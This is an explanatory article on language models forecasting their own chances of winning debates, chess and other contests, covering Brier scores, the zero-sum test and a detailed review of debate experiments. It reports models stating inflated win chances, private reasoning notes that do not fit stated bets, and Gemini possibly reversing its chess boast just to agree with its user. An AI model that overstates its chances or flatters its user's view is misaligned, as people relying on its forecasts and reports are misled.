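# Language models predicting their own chances of winning games and competitive tasks

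## What a forecast of one's own victory is and how it is scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to prompts. It can play chess, bet at poker and argue for or against a motion in a formal debate. A researcher can interrupt the contest and ask the model for the probability that it will win. The probability it states is called a *win forecast*. When the contest is over, the researcher can compare the forecast with the result.

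Few studies directly ask models for their chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, for example, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models from early 2025 to give theirs as a number from 0 to 100 after every speech of a debate. Most other work measures something close to a win forecast, and its results may not apply to win forecasts themselves.

### Neighbouring quantities

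The most common substitute for a forecast of victory is a model's confidence in its own answer. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models to describe their own behaviour consistently, describes a simple version. The model reads a question and, before answering, states its chance of getting it right. The researcher then samples many answers to the question and compares the stated chance with the share that are correct. No opponent is involved and the question's difficulty is fixed, whereas a forecast of victory has to allow for a rival whose strength may change.

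Confidence in a single step differs even more from a win forecast. A chess player in a lost position can be 95% sure of having found the best move and still give itself a 5% chance of winning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) makes this distinction for agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many actions. At each action, the agent states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Often several actions are acceptable at one step, so only the final outcome gives a clear label. This is close to a win forecast, though again the agent has no opponent.

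A player may also hold beliefs about what it cannot see, such as the opponent's cards, and it can play successfully even when these *hidden-state beliefs* are poor. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested models on a chess variant in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the secret royal piece wins. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece that it had given at least a one-half probability of being royal, the piece was royal in 1 of 62 cases. Joshi points out that a model with such poor beliefs can still win, because it may capture the right piece for another reason or by accident. Training a model to play better does not necessarily make its beliefs accurate. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a model trained on good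 play predicted its opponent's action probabilities with a mean squared error of 0.131, which was better than the untrained model's 0.168 but worse than the 0.052 from a constant guess.

A model may also estimate its Elo rating, a measure of strength at chess and similar games, but this gives a forecast only when combined with the opponent's rating. Healy and Moore, in an abstract quoted in the forum post *Bayesian overconfidence*, distinguish between people overestimating their own performance, overplacing it relative to others, and being too precise in their beliefs. Either of the first two could inflate a win forecast, since a model might overrate its own play, or judge its own play correctly and underrate its opponent's.

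### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* means that a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often it wins. For example, a calibrated forecaster wins about 70% of the contests in which it gives itself a 70% chance. A single game can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because even a calibrated one should lose about three in ten of those contests. *Overconfidence* here means that stated chances of success are higher on average than the actual success rate.

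The usual score for a set of forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the results.

Suppose three models each play ten games and win five. The first forecasts an 80% chance of winning before every game. Its penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each win and 0.8² = 0.64 for each loss, for an average of 0.34. The second forecasts 50% every time. The third can tell weak opponents from strong ones. It forecasts 80% against five weak opponents and beats four of them, and forecasts 20% against five strong ones and beats one.

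| Model | Forecasts | Wins | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% in all ten games | 5 of 10 | 80% | 0.34 |
| Second | 50% in all ten games | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Third | 80% in five games, 20% in five | 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 50% | 0.16 |

The second and third models are both calibrated, but only the third model's forecasts separate likely wins from likely losses. This separation lowers its Brier score, which is the unpredictability of the results (0.25 here), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separation. The first model's penalty is 0.09, the square of its 30-point excess, and the third model's credit is also 0.09. Because good calibration and good separation both lower the score, a study that reports only the score does not show which of the two a model has.

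Squaring the distance makes the true probability the best forecast to state. Hathidara uses the score as a training reward and gives the derivation. If the true chance of success is *p* and the model states *c*, the expected reward is 1 minus the variance of the outcome minus (*c* − *p*)². The variance does not depend on what the model states, so the reward is highest when *c* equals *p*. With a true chance of 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while a forecast of 80% has a worse score of 0.28. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Averaging the plain distance instead of its square would lose this property. At a true chance of 60%, an honest forecaster would expect a distance of 0.48 and one that claimed certainty of success would expect 0.40, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

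Two other measures are common. *Expected calibration error* sorts forecasts into bins (Hathidara uses ten equal ones) and averages the gap between stated probability and success rate across them, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, so a model that forecasts 95% before every win and 90% before every loss gets a perfect AUROC even if it is badly overconfident.

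Sample size limits all of these. A player with a true 80% chance of winning each game will win five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. The first model in the table is therefore probably overconfident, but ten games are too few to be sure.

### The zero-sum test

Everything so far assumes that the winner is known. Identifying the winner is trivial in chess but may be the hardest part in a debate. Prasad and Nguyen found their panel of AI judges too unreliable to use as the standard, so they relied on the structure of the contest instead.

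In a *zero-sum contest*, one side's gain is the other's loss, so without draws, the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 100%. If both sides forecast their own chances in each contest, exactly half of the forecasts come from winners. Calibrated forecasts match the rate of success on average, so over many contests they must average 50%. If they average 65%, they are 15 points too high, and showing this doesn't require a judge to decide who won.

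In a single contest, both sides can rationally put their own chance of winning above 50%, because they may know different things. Prasad and Nguyen extend the reasoning above to this case when they call it mathematically impossible for both sides to hold a chance above 50%. That is true of the chances an all-knowing observer would give, but not of forecasts made with different information.

In a simple example, two players each draw one card from a pack numbered 1 to 10, and the higher card wins. A player who holds the 9 knows that eight of the nine remaining cards lose to it, and correctly forecasts an 8/9, or 89%, chance of winning. If the opponent holds the 8, the opponent correctly forecasts 7/9, or 78%. The two forecasts add up to 167%, though neither player has made a mistake. Across all deals, however, each card is equally likely, so the forecasts range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/9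 and average exactly 50%. In 22% of deals, both players hold a 6 or better and forecast more than 50%, but these are balanced by another 22% in which both hold a 5 or worse and forecast less than 50%.

Economists showed this for people well before anyone tested language models. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) re-examines the familiar finding that most drivers rate themselves above average. In its example, a third of drivers are bad, a third middling and a third good, with chances of an accident in a given period of 4/5, 2/5 and 0. No driver knows his own type at first. After one period, 3/5 of drivers have had no accident, and by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) each of them has a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. So 60% of drivers justifiably rate themselves better than average. The remaining 40% put their chance of being bad at 2/3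 and of being good at zero. Averaged over all drivers, these beliefs assign a third to each type, which matches the true distribution. The paper also rejects the economist Colin Camerer's claim that two firms cannot both think themselves more likely than the other to have the most skill. The ten cards are a counterexample of the same kind.

*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011), the published version, states that better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence. The average of full probabilities can show it. In *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore designed two experiments with easy quizzes to address this objection and still found that people placed themselves too high.

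Head counts become informative when they are extreme enough. When both sides say 75%, one wins and one loses, but calibrated forecasts of 75% should produce three wins for every loss. Each such contest must therefore be balanced by two others in which only one side says 75% and that side wins. This means calibrated players can both say 75% or more in at most a third of their contests. In the card game, calibrated players do so in fewer than 7% of deals.

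The average has to include every contest and both sides, because a subset can mislead. When the 8 is dealt against the 9, for example, correct forecasts average 83% rather than 50%. Draws lower the benchmark below 50%, since a drawn game has no winner. The players also need to know the conditions they play under. A player who believed that the pack ran from 1 to 8 would overestimate its chances with nearly every card. The test would correctly show an error, but the error would be about the pack rather than the player's own ability.

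Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If one model always says 90% and its equally strong rival always says 10%, their forecasts average 50%, but both are wrong. *Self-play*, a contest between two copies of the same model, largely removes this problem because neither copy is stronger. The sides may still be unequal. In chess, White moves first, so the copy playing White may rightly state more than 50%, provided that the copy playing Black states correspondingly less.

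How far private information can move two players' forecasts from a total of 100% depends on the contest. Poker players hide their cards, while chess players both see the whole board. If draws were impossible in chess, two ideal forecasters who agreed about each other's skill would give chances of winning that add up to 100%. The debates fall in between but are closer to chess, because each model had read every speech except its opponent's latest when it gave its forecast.

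### Why expected forecasts do not drift

Researchers can ask for a forecast more than once during a contest. A calibrated forecaster may revise its forecast as often as the evidence warrants, but it cannot expect the forecast to rise, because if it expected to say 70% tomorrow, it would already have reason to say 70% today.

In the card game, a player's chance of winning is 50% before they look at their card. After they look, it is somewhere from 0 to 100%, and the average over the ten possible cards is still 50%. Suppose a player holds the 8, which gives a 7/9 chance of winning, and is about to learn whether the opponent's card is higher than 5. There is a 5/9 chance that the card is 5 or lower, in which case the forecast rises to 100%. There is a 4/9 chance that it is the 6, 7, 9 or 10, in which case the forecast falls to 50%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities,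 is 7/9, the same as the present forecast, as the rule requires. A rise is more likely than a fall here, but the fall is bigger. A run of small rises can therefore occur even when the forecasts are sound, so a check has to use the size of the changes as well as their number.

Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*: the expected value of the next forecast, given what the forecaster knows now, equals the present one. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested language models for this property in *Martingale Score*. They used a second model to rate how strongly a model's text leaned each way at the start and end of its reasoning, then computed how well the starting belief predicted the change. For a rational reasoner, it should not predict the change at all. A single update can't show irrationality, they note, since a model that leaned towards yes may then have found good evidence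 for yes. Over many questions, however, beliefs in several families of models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The questions concerned future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, and none concerned a contest that the model itself might win.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) had earlier found milder departures from the property. When models continued simulated sequences of coin flips, most kept roughly to the property over short continuations but departed from it over longer ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same standard to a model's successive answers to one question, treating a belief as stable when it does not shift systematically.

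For win forecasts, the useful check is the average change over both sides, which is simpler than the score He and colleagues use. Their score is the slope of a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief. If every forecast rose by ten points, the slope would be zero and the score would miss the drift. In a zero-sum contest, news that is good for one side is bad for the other, so calibrated forecasts that average 50% at the start must still average 50% at the end. One player's forecast can normally rise during a game, but *confidence escalation*, a rise in the average win forecast of both sides as a contest goes on, is an error unless the average began below 50% and the rise merely corrects it.

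### Percentages, bets and refusals

Researchers can obtain a forecast by asking the model for a percentage or a bet. They can also let the model choose whether to play, and infer the forecast from its choice.

Prasad and Nguyen mixed the first two. They asked their models for a "confidence bet" from 0 to 100, which stood for the chance of winning, and told them to think of the number as an amount in dollars. But a chance of winning and a stake are different quantities. At even odds, a bettor who stakes *s* with a chance *p* of winning expects to gain *s*(2*p* − 1), which grows with the stake whenever *p* exceeds 50%. A risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about the average gain, would therefore stake all 100 dollars whether the chance was 51% or 99%, and nothing if it was below 50%, and would never have a reason to stake 75.

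More cautious bettors do vary their stakes. The Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bankroll, sets the fraction to stake at even odds to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning. A bettor with a 60% chance would stake a fifth of the bankroll, and one with a 75% chance would stake half. Under this rule, a stake of 75 out of 100 would imply a believed chance of 87.5%. Since the same stake can reflect quite different beliefs, we can't infer a bettor's belief from it without knowing their attitude to risk.

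In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) bet at even odds on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, so they were not forecasting their own success. They started with a million units of an invented currency and could stake up to 100,000 on each prediction. Larger stakes went with better predictions: the models were right about 74% of the time with stakes of 1,000 or less and about 99% of the time with stakes of 40,000 or more. Stake size therefore ranked the models' confidence well, but it did not work as a scale of probability, since predictions with stakes of at most 1% of the permitted maximum were still right about three times in four. The budget may partly explain why the models varied their stakes, because each round contained 150 bets and the starting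 bankroll covered only ten at the maximum.

A designer can make the stake more informative by attaching a penalty to it. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) adds a penalty that rises with the square of the stake. If a bettor expects to gain *A* per unit staked and the penalty on a stake *w* is *cw*², its expected net gain *Aw* − *cw*² is greatest at *w* = *A*/(2*c*). A bettor that expects to gain twice as much per unit should therefore stake twice as much. The bettor still has to estimate *A* correctly, and an overconfident model may stake too much.

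A choice to play or decline reveals the least about a player's forecast. If entry costs 30 and the prize is 100, a risk-neutral player enters whenever it thinks its chance of winning exceeds 30%, so entering shows only that its estimate was above 30%. Benoît and Dubra note that actions, like rankings, only summarize what somebody believes. A language model's action also may not follow from its stated belief. Joshi therefore asks separately whether a model's probabilities match the facts and whether its moves match its probabilities. A model that bets heavily whenever it gives itself a 90% chance of winning, and wins half of those contests, acts consistently but is badly calibrated.

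## Debates in which both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen's debate experiment, published in May 2025, is the most direct test of win forecasts. Debate suited their purpose because a motion can't favour both sides at once.

### How the debates worked

Ten models took part: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B; OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini; Alibaba's Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B; and DeepSeek's general chat model and a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. Several were among their makers' smaller, cheaper models even in early 2025, so the paper somewhat overstates their standing when it calls the group state of the art. By October 2026, all ten had been out for at least a year and a half.

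Pairs of models held 60 debates on six policy motions adapted from a school debating championship. One motion would make US state governors face recall elections if enough voters petitioned. Another would have governments oversee private space companies instead of running space programmes themselves. In each debate, one model (the proposition) argued for the motion and the other (the opposition) argued against it. Both gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech.

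Both sides wrote at the same time in each round. A model wrote its opening without seeing its opponent's, but it read the opponent's opening before its rebuttal and the opponent's rebuttal before its closing speech. Right after each speech, it gave its win forecast as a "bet" from 0 to 100 and explained the number in a private note. The opponent saw neither.

A model had read only its own speech when it made its first forecast. By its last, it had read five of the six speeches, four of which its opponent had also read. It made each forecast just after giving its own speech and just before it could read the reply. A debater's case may look strongest to it at that point, but that doesn't excuse a high forecast, because the model knew its opponent was writing a speech too.

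### The forecasts

The opening forecasts averaged 72.9%. Debates are zero-sum, so calibrated forecasts from both sides would have averaged 50%, about 23 points lower. The models' averages were all too high, ranging from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for the small DeepSeek model. The standard deviation of the individual forecasts was 7.9 points, so most fell between about 65% and 81%.

A strong debater may rightly expect to win more than half of its debates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which paired several models against each other, o3 won more than 70% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash won less than half. A model as strong as o3 could correctly put its chances at 70% before debating an average opponent. But for the group's estimates to be accurate overall, weaker models would have to put theirs well below 50%, and none of the ten in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment did so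 on average. The main experiment therefore shows that the models were overconfident as a group, but not how overconfident each one was.

The average forecast then rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. The average rose for nine of the ten models over the course of the debates. Gemma 3 27B's rose the most, from 68% to 88%, and QwQ-32B's finished highest, at 93%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65% to 64%.

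A forecast of 72.9% means odds of about 2.7 to 1 on winning, and one of 83.3% means about 5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a debater that moves from the first to the second has treated what it read in between as nearly twice as likely if it was going to win as if it was going to lose. One side in a debate may well have evidence like that, but both sides can't. The rise in the average forecast also can't have corrected earlier underconfidence, because the average began far above 50%.

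In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this "a logical impossibility", which is too strong for any single debate, but calibrated forecasters should do it in at most a third of their debates, or 20 out of 60. If the debates were independent, calibrated debaters would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 37. The debates weren't fully independent, since the same ten models and six motions recurred, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

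In each of the same 37 debates, the two sides' forecasts were less accurate on average than a pair of 50% forecasts would have been, whichever side won. Both sides put their chances at 75% or higher, so the lowest possible average Brier penalty occurs when one side forecasts 100% and wins while the other forecasts 75% and loses. The winner's penalty is then 0 and the loser's is 0.75², or 0.56, for an average of 0.28. Two forecasts of 50% would have averaged 0.25.

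This extends to the closing forecasts as a whole. They averaged 33 points too high and had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The Brier score is the sum of the squared average excess (0.11), the variance of the forecasts (0.01) and the variance of the results (0.25), minus a term that is larger when winners receive higher forecasts than losers. That term can't exceed twice the product of the two standard deviations, or 2 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.10. So even if the highest forecasts had all gone to winners, the score would have been at least about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 the models would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

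### Changing the opponent and the instructions

The models may have expected to win because they didn't know whom they faced. A model that has mostly encountered writers weaker than itself might reasonably expect a weaker opponent. Prasad and Nguyen therefore ran further debates in which they changed the opponent, the instructions or whether the bets were private.

| Condition | Average opening forecast | Average closing forecast | Change in points |
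|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets (the main experiment) | 72.9% | 83.3% | +10 |
| Two copies of one model, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% | +11 |
| Two copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | +7 |
| Two copies, bets made public | 63.5% | 74.1% | +11 |
| Instruction to consider also why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% | +3 |

When models debated copies of themselves, their opening forecasts of winning were nine points lower than against other models. The drop probably came from what the prompt told them about their opponent, since neither copy had read anything by the other at that stage. The models adjusted somewhat for facing an equal, but much less than they should have. Their forecasts rose afterwards as steeply as they had against other models.

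Self-play also shows which models were overconfident, because a model's average forecast should be 50% however good it is at debating. The next table gives each model's average opening forecast in three of the conditions, rounded to the nearest percent. Each average comes from about a dozen forecasts.

| Model | Against other models | Against its own copy | Against its own copy, told 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
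| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72% | 71% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 75% | 55% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (14B) | 79% | 77% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 67% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 70% | 50% |
| Qwen-Max | 73% | 62% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 79% | 71% | 50% |

When debating themselves, nine of the ten models initially put their average chance of winning above 50%, but they differed from one another far more than in the main experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's chat model came within about six points of 50%, the correct forecast. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and the distilled DeepSeek model gave nearly the same forecasts as they had in the main experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged below 50%, but it made only twelve forecasts, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Its average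 therefore has a standard error of about eight points, and the model might not have been underconfident.

This makes it hard to describe overconfidence as a single trait that all models share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B look equally and mildly overconfident in the first column, but in the second Claude is at 56% and Gemma at 69%.

In the most informative variation, the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. The opening forecasts averaged 50.0%, and o3-mini forecast 50% every time. The exact average was partly luck, because low forecasts from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max offset high ones from GPT-4o mini and others. Still, the instruction clearly worked at the start. Over the next two rounds, the average rose to 57.1%.

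One copy may argue better than the other, so a single forecast can rightly move away from 50%, but the average should stay there. Instead, the average rises by 7 points, compared with 11 in ordinary self-play, even though the prompt had stated the 50% chance as a fact. The overconfidence in these debates therefore has at least two parts. Information about the opponent can remove the overconfidence at the start, but confidence still rises during the debate.

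Public bets were almost the same as private ones, averaging half a point lower at the opening and one point lower at the close. This suggests that models were not inflating their numbers to intimidate an opponent or impress an audience, which would have made the public bets higher. Seeing an opponent's bet also gives a debater a new reason to doubt its own. If two copies of the same model each announce 64%, their claims add up to 128%, and at least one should come down, but on average both went up.

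Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to think through why they would win and to consider explicitly why the opponent might. The average forecast still rose, but only by three points. Opening forecasts were 67%, still 17 points too high. The instruction limited the rise but left most of the opening excess in place, roughly the reverse of what the 50% statement did.

### Who won the debates

None of these comparisons uses the results of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen found the AI judges too unreliable to use. The judges often disagreed with one another and gave about 70% of the debates to the opposition. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model did better in debates where it gave itself an 80% chance of winning than in those where it said 65%.

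Unreliable judges pull observed win rates towards 50%, which can make an accurate debater look miscalibrated. Suppose a debater correctly gives itself an 80% chance of deserving to win, and the judges pick the deserving side 70% of the time. The debater will win 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of such debates, so it will appear overconfident by 18 points. A debater that correctly gave itself a 20% chance would win 38% and appear underconfident by the same amount.

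The opposition's 70% win rate could mean that the motions were easier to attack than to defend, or that the judges were biased. At the opening, models arguing for the motion gave themselves about a 75% chance of winning, and models arguing against it about 71%. If the motions were easier to attack and the opposition deserved its 70% win rate, its forecasts were about right on average and the proposition's were 45 points too high. If the motions were balanced and the judges favored the opposition, both sides' forecasts were over 20 points too high. The total excess is about 46 points per debate in both cases, but in the first, the models arguing for the motion also failed to notice that their side was at a large disadvantage.

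There is good reason to suspect that the order of the arguments swayed the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave AI judges each debate twice, switching which side came first. Under one of its prompts, judges built on a Gemma model were right 77.0% of the time before reading any debate. Their accuracy rose to 94.8% when the correct side came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second. Accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 58.6% for a Qwen model, and from 86.5% to 53.5% for a Llama model, when the correct side came second instead of first. These judges were weak models deciding questions of fact, and the effect varied with the format and the judge, so the numbers don't carry over to a panel deciding policy debates. But a judge with this bias could easily give 70% of debates to one side when the two were evenly matched.

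Researchers could measure calibration properly by using human judges, or AI judges that read every debate in both orders. This wouldn't change the finding that the forecasts were too high, because that finding doesn't depend on the verdicts.

### Whether the bets were beliefs

Another objection is that the numbers might not be probabilities. The models received no reward for accurate forecasts and no penalty for inaccurate ones, and the instructions presented the number as both a chance of winning and an amount to bet.

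In some debates, the models were told they had a 50% chance of winning. If they had treated the number they gave as a stake and followed the Kelly rule, they would have answered zero. They mostly answered near 50, which is some evidence that they took the scale to mean their chance of winning. It isn't conclusive, because some of them may have simply copied the number in the prompt.

The models would look more overconfident if their bets had been Kelly stakes rather than probabilities. At even odds, a Kelly stake of 72.9 out of 100 implies a believed chance of winning of about 86%, and a stake of 83.3 implies about 92%.

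A looser version of the objection is harder to answer. A model may have no settled estimate of its chances and may simply write the kind of confident-sounding number that people write in similar situations. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) gives some support to this worry. In one of its experiments, models gave their confidence in statements about the future and then bet on those statements at market odds. Their bets were often not rational given the confidence they had stated. If a model's stated probability can differ from the one its bets imply, a single number described as both a probability and a bet may not establish what the model expects.

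Prasad and Nguyen also found that the reasoning in a model's private notes sometimes did not fit the number it bet. They take this as a warning about *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the text a model writes on its way to an answer, which people often read as an account of how the model reached it. This finding is weaker than the others because, unlike the averages, it depends on interpretation. Someone has to decide what probability a note implies, and ordinary prose rarely implies an exact one. A debater might write that its opponent has exposed a gap in its evidence and still bet 80, which is consistent if the gap is minor. Some mismatches are surely real, but readers could disagree about how many.

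The experiment shows that the models state chances of winning that are too high, and that these stated chances rise as the debate goes on. This matters to anyone who plans to use a model's forecast. The experiment didn't test whether a model would also act on those numbers, for instance by refusing a fair settlement in the middle of a dispute. A version with a proper scoring rule, and a prompt explaining that an honest number would earn the most, would help to distinguish careless reporting from mistaken belief.

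### College debaters

Human debaters also overestimate their chances of winning. Meer and Van Wesep, in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, compared American college debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. Prasad and Nguyen, who use the study as their human benchmark, report that the debaters' forecasts averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points. The models' opening forecasts averaged 72.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

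The eight-point difference between the averages doesn't mean very much. The students knew things about their opponents and the tournament that a model starting from a prompt did not, and they might have been better debaters than average, which would justify some of the excess over 50%. The difference in spread is more interesting. With an average of 65% and a standard deviation of 35 points, many students must have given themselves a poor chance, which the models almost never did.

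The models' opening forecasts had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Even if subtracting 23 points from each one made them perfectly calibrated, they would improve the Brier score by only 0.006 (0.079²) compared with saying 50% every time. Students' forecasts, with a standard deviation of 35 points, could improve it by up to 0.12 if they were calibrated. The students were overconfident, but their forecasts varied enough that correcting them could help more.

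A narrow spread of forecasts is reasonable at the opening, when a debater has seen nothing of its opponent and has little basis for distinguishing one debate from another. A steady 50% would have been an excellent forecast at that point. After reading two of the opponent's speeches, a good forecaster should often be able to tell that it is behind. Its forecasts should then spread out in both directions, but the models' forecasts mostly moved up.

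Meer and Van Wesep distinguish between the average error of the students' forecasts, which shows bias, and the variability of the error, which shows how precise the forecasts are. Experienced debaters were still overconfident on average, but their predictions became more precise. Meer and Van Wesep were testing a theory by the economists Compte and Postlewaite, in which some overconfidence survives because confidence improves performance, and they think the results support it. The results also show that people can get better at telling good chances from bad ones while remaining too optimistic overall, so comparing them with language models on average error alone would miss this improvement.

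A second study of human debaters did reward accuracy. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue and became more confident in its position, although random assignment should have left the two groups with the same views on average. The effect persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. An earlier version of the paper reports that the shift took place before the debate began.

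That makes it less likely that Prasad and Nguyen would have seen calibrated forecasts if they had paid for accuracy, though evidence about students with money at stake may not apply to language models. The timing of the bias also differed. The human debaters persuaded themselves while preparing, and exchanging arguments did not undo this, whereas the models started with a similar bias that grew during the exchange.

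### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment with models from 2026, although later papers cite it, including *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), which studies panels made up of copies of one model. The forecasts in the tables above therefore describe ten models from early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but greater skill at arguing does not guarantee better judgement about who is winning. The size of the bias may also have changed, given that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two models from the same company, already differed by 15 points in self-play.

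The closest later work studies cooperative debates, in which models discuss a question to answer it correctly. These studies measure a model's confidence in its answer, not in its chance of beating an opponent. Both models can reasonably become more confident during such a discussion because both can end up right, whereas only one side can win a competitive debate.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) had Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debate questions about cause and effect. Neither model ever gave a confidence below 60%. When a model kept its answer after the other criticised it, its confidence did not fall. This resembles the drift in the competitive debates, since a model should usually become less sure when another capable model disagrees, at least until it finds the other's mistake. When a model gave way, it often became more confident in the opponent's answer than it had been in its own. The models also gave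 way more readily to confident opponents, which suggests that high stated confidence may influence the other side even when it carries little information. The researchers could not tell whether the confident arguments were better or whether the models were responding to the number itself.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports more extreme figures from teams of identical models that either debated their answers or corrected them in isolation. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, a Ministral model reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 after debate, but only 14.4% of its answers were correct. Across the models tested, 78.5% to 95.6% of confidence scores were exactly 100. A score of 100 cannot rise, so an experimenter looking for confidence escalation in such a model would first have to ask in a way that produced lower scores.

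Debate also made the confidence scores less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On one set of hard general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model working alone was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. After debate, the gap was 1.4 points. Ministral's gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5, and a Llama model's from 3.1 to 1.5. The gaps were small even before the models communicated, when the correlation between confidence and correctness was at most 0.17.

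Yet models can evidently recognise a better argument and change their answer because of it. *CRAwDAD* counted 577 cases in which debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. In a competitive debate, a model can't change sides, so it can only show that it found the other side's argument better by lowering its forecast of winning.

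## Claimed and actual strength at chess

The result of a chess game is clear without a judge, so a researcher could measure a model's calibration directly by asking for its chance of winning before each of several hundred games and then counting the wins. Published work has mostly measured how well models play, without collecting their forecasts. The best-known forecasts come from matches an engineer set up between language models and an old games console.

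### The Atari matches

In June 2025, Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600. Time Extension's *OpenAI's ChatGPT lost a game of chess against the 48-year-old Atari 2600* (2025) reports that the model was ChatGPT 4o and that the game lasted an hour and a half. The cartridge won at its beginner level. By Caruso's account, ChatGPT mistook rooks for bishops, missed pawn forks (a pawn attacking two pieces at once) and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. It blamed the Atari's abstract icons, but it played no better after he switched to standard chess notation.

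ChatGPT predicted that it would beat an Atari chess cartridge, but it lost. In *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, Hong quotes a post in which Caruso wrote that ChatGPT had called itself a strong player, claimed it would easily beat a program that looks only one or two moves ahead, and asked him to set up the game. Microsoft's Copilot, which also lost to the cartridge, claimed beforehand that it could look 10 to 15 moves ahead but would stick to three to five against such a weak opponent.

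Google's Gemini never played the Atari. It first told Caruso that it would dominate, and in *Google's Gemini gets cold feet, backs out of chess match*, Satish quotes its claim that it could "think millions of moves ahead". According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI backed out of a chess match*, Caruso replied that he had run the earlier matches, and that the "misplaced confidence" of two models that had both "predicted easy victories" stood out. Gemini then answered that it would "struggle immensely" and suggested cancelling the match.

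These reports are anecdotal, since neither ChatGPT nor Copilot gave a probability, only one game is described for each, and nearly everything known about the conversations comes from Caruso. The public was also much more likely to hear about a confident forecast that failed, because a win over a console from the 1970s would hardly have made the news. If "easily" meant a 95% chance, two calibrated models would both lose only once in 400 tries, so the losses would be strong evidence of overconfidence if someone had picked the matches in advance.

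Hong describes the cartridge as checking every option for the next one or two moves, so ChatGPT seems to have been roughly right about its opponent but badly wrong about its own play.

Gemini's retreat is harder to interpret. It may have lowered its forecast because two similar models had lost, which was good evidence that it would lose too. But Caruso had also told it that the others' confidence was misplaced, so it may simply have been agreeing with its user. Telling another copy of Gemini that the two models had won would help separate these explanations. The match never took place, so neither the boast nor the retreat can be compared with a result.

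### Turning a rating into a forecast

"Strong player" is too vague to check, but anyone can turn an Elo rating into a forecast. If a player is rated *R* and the opponent *R*ₒ, the player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₒ − *R*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Two equal players each expect 50%.

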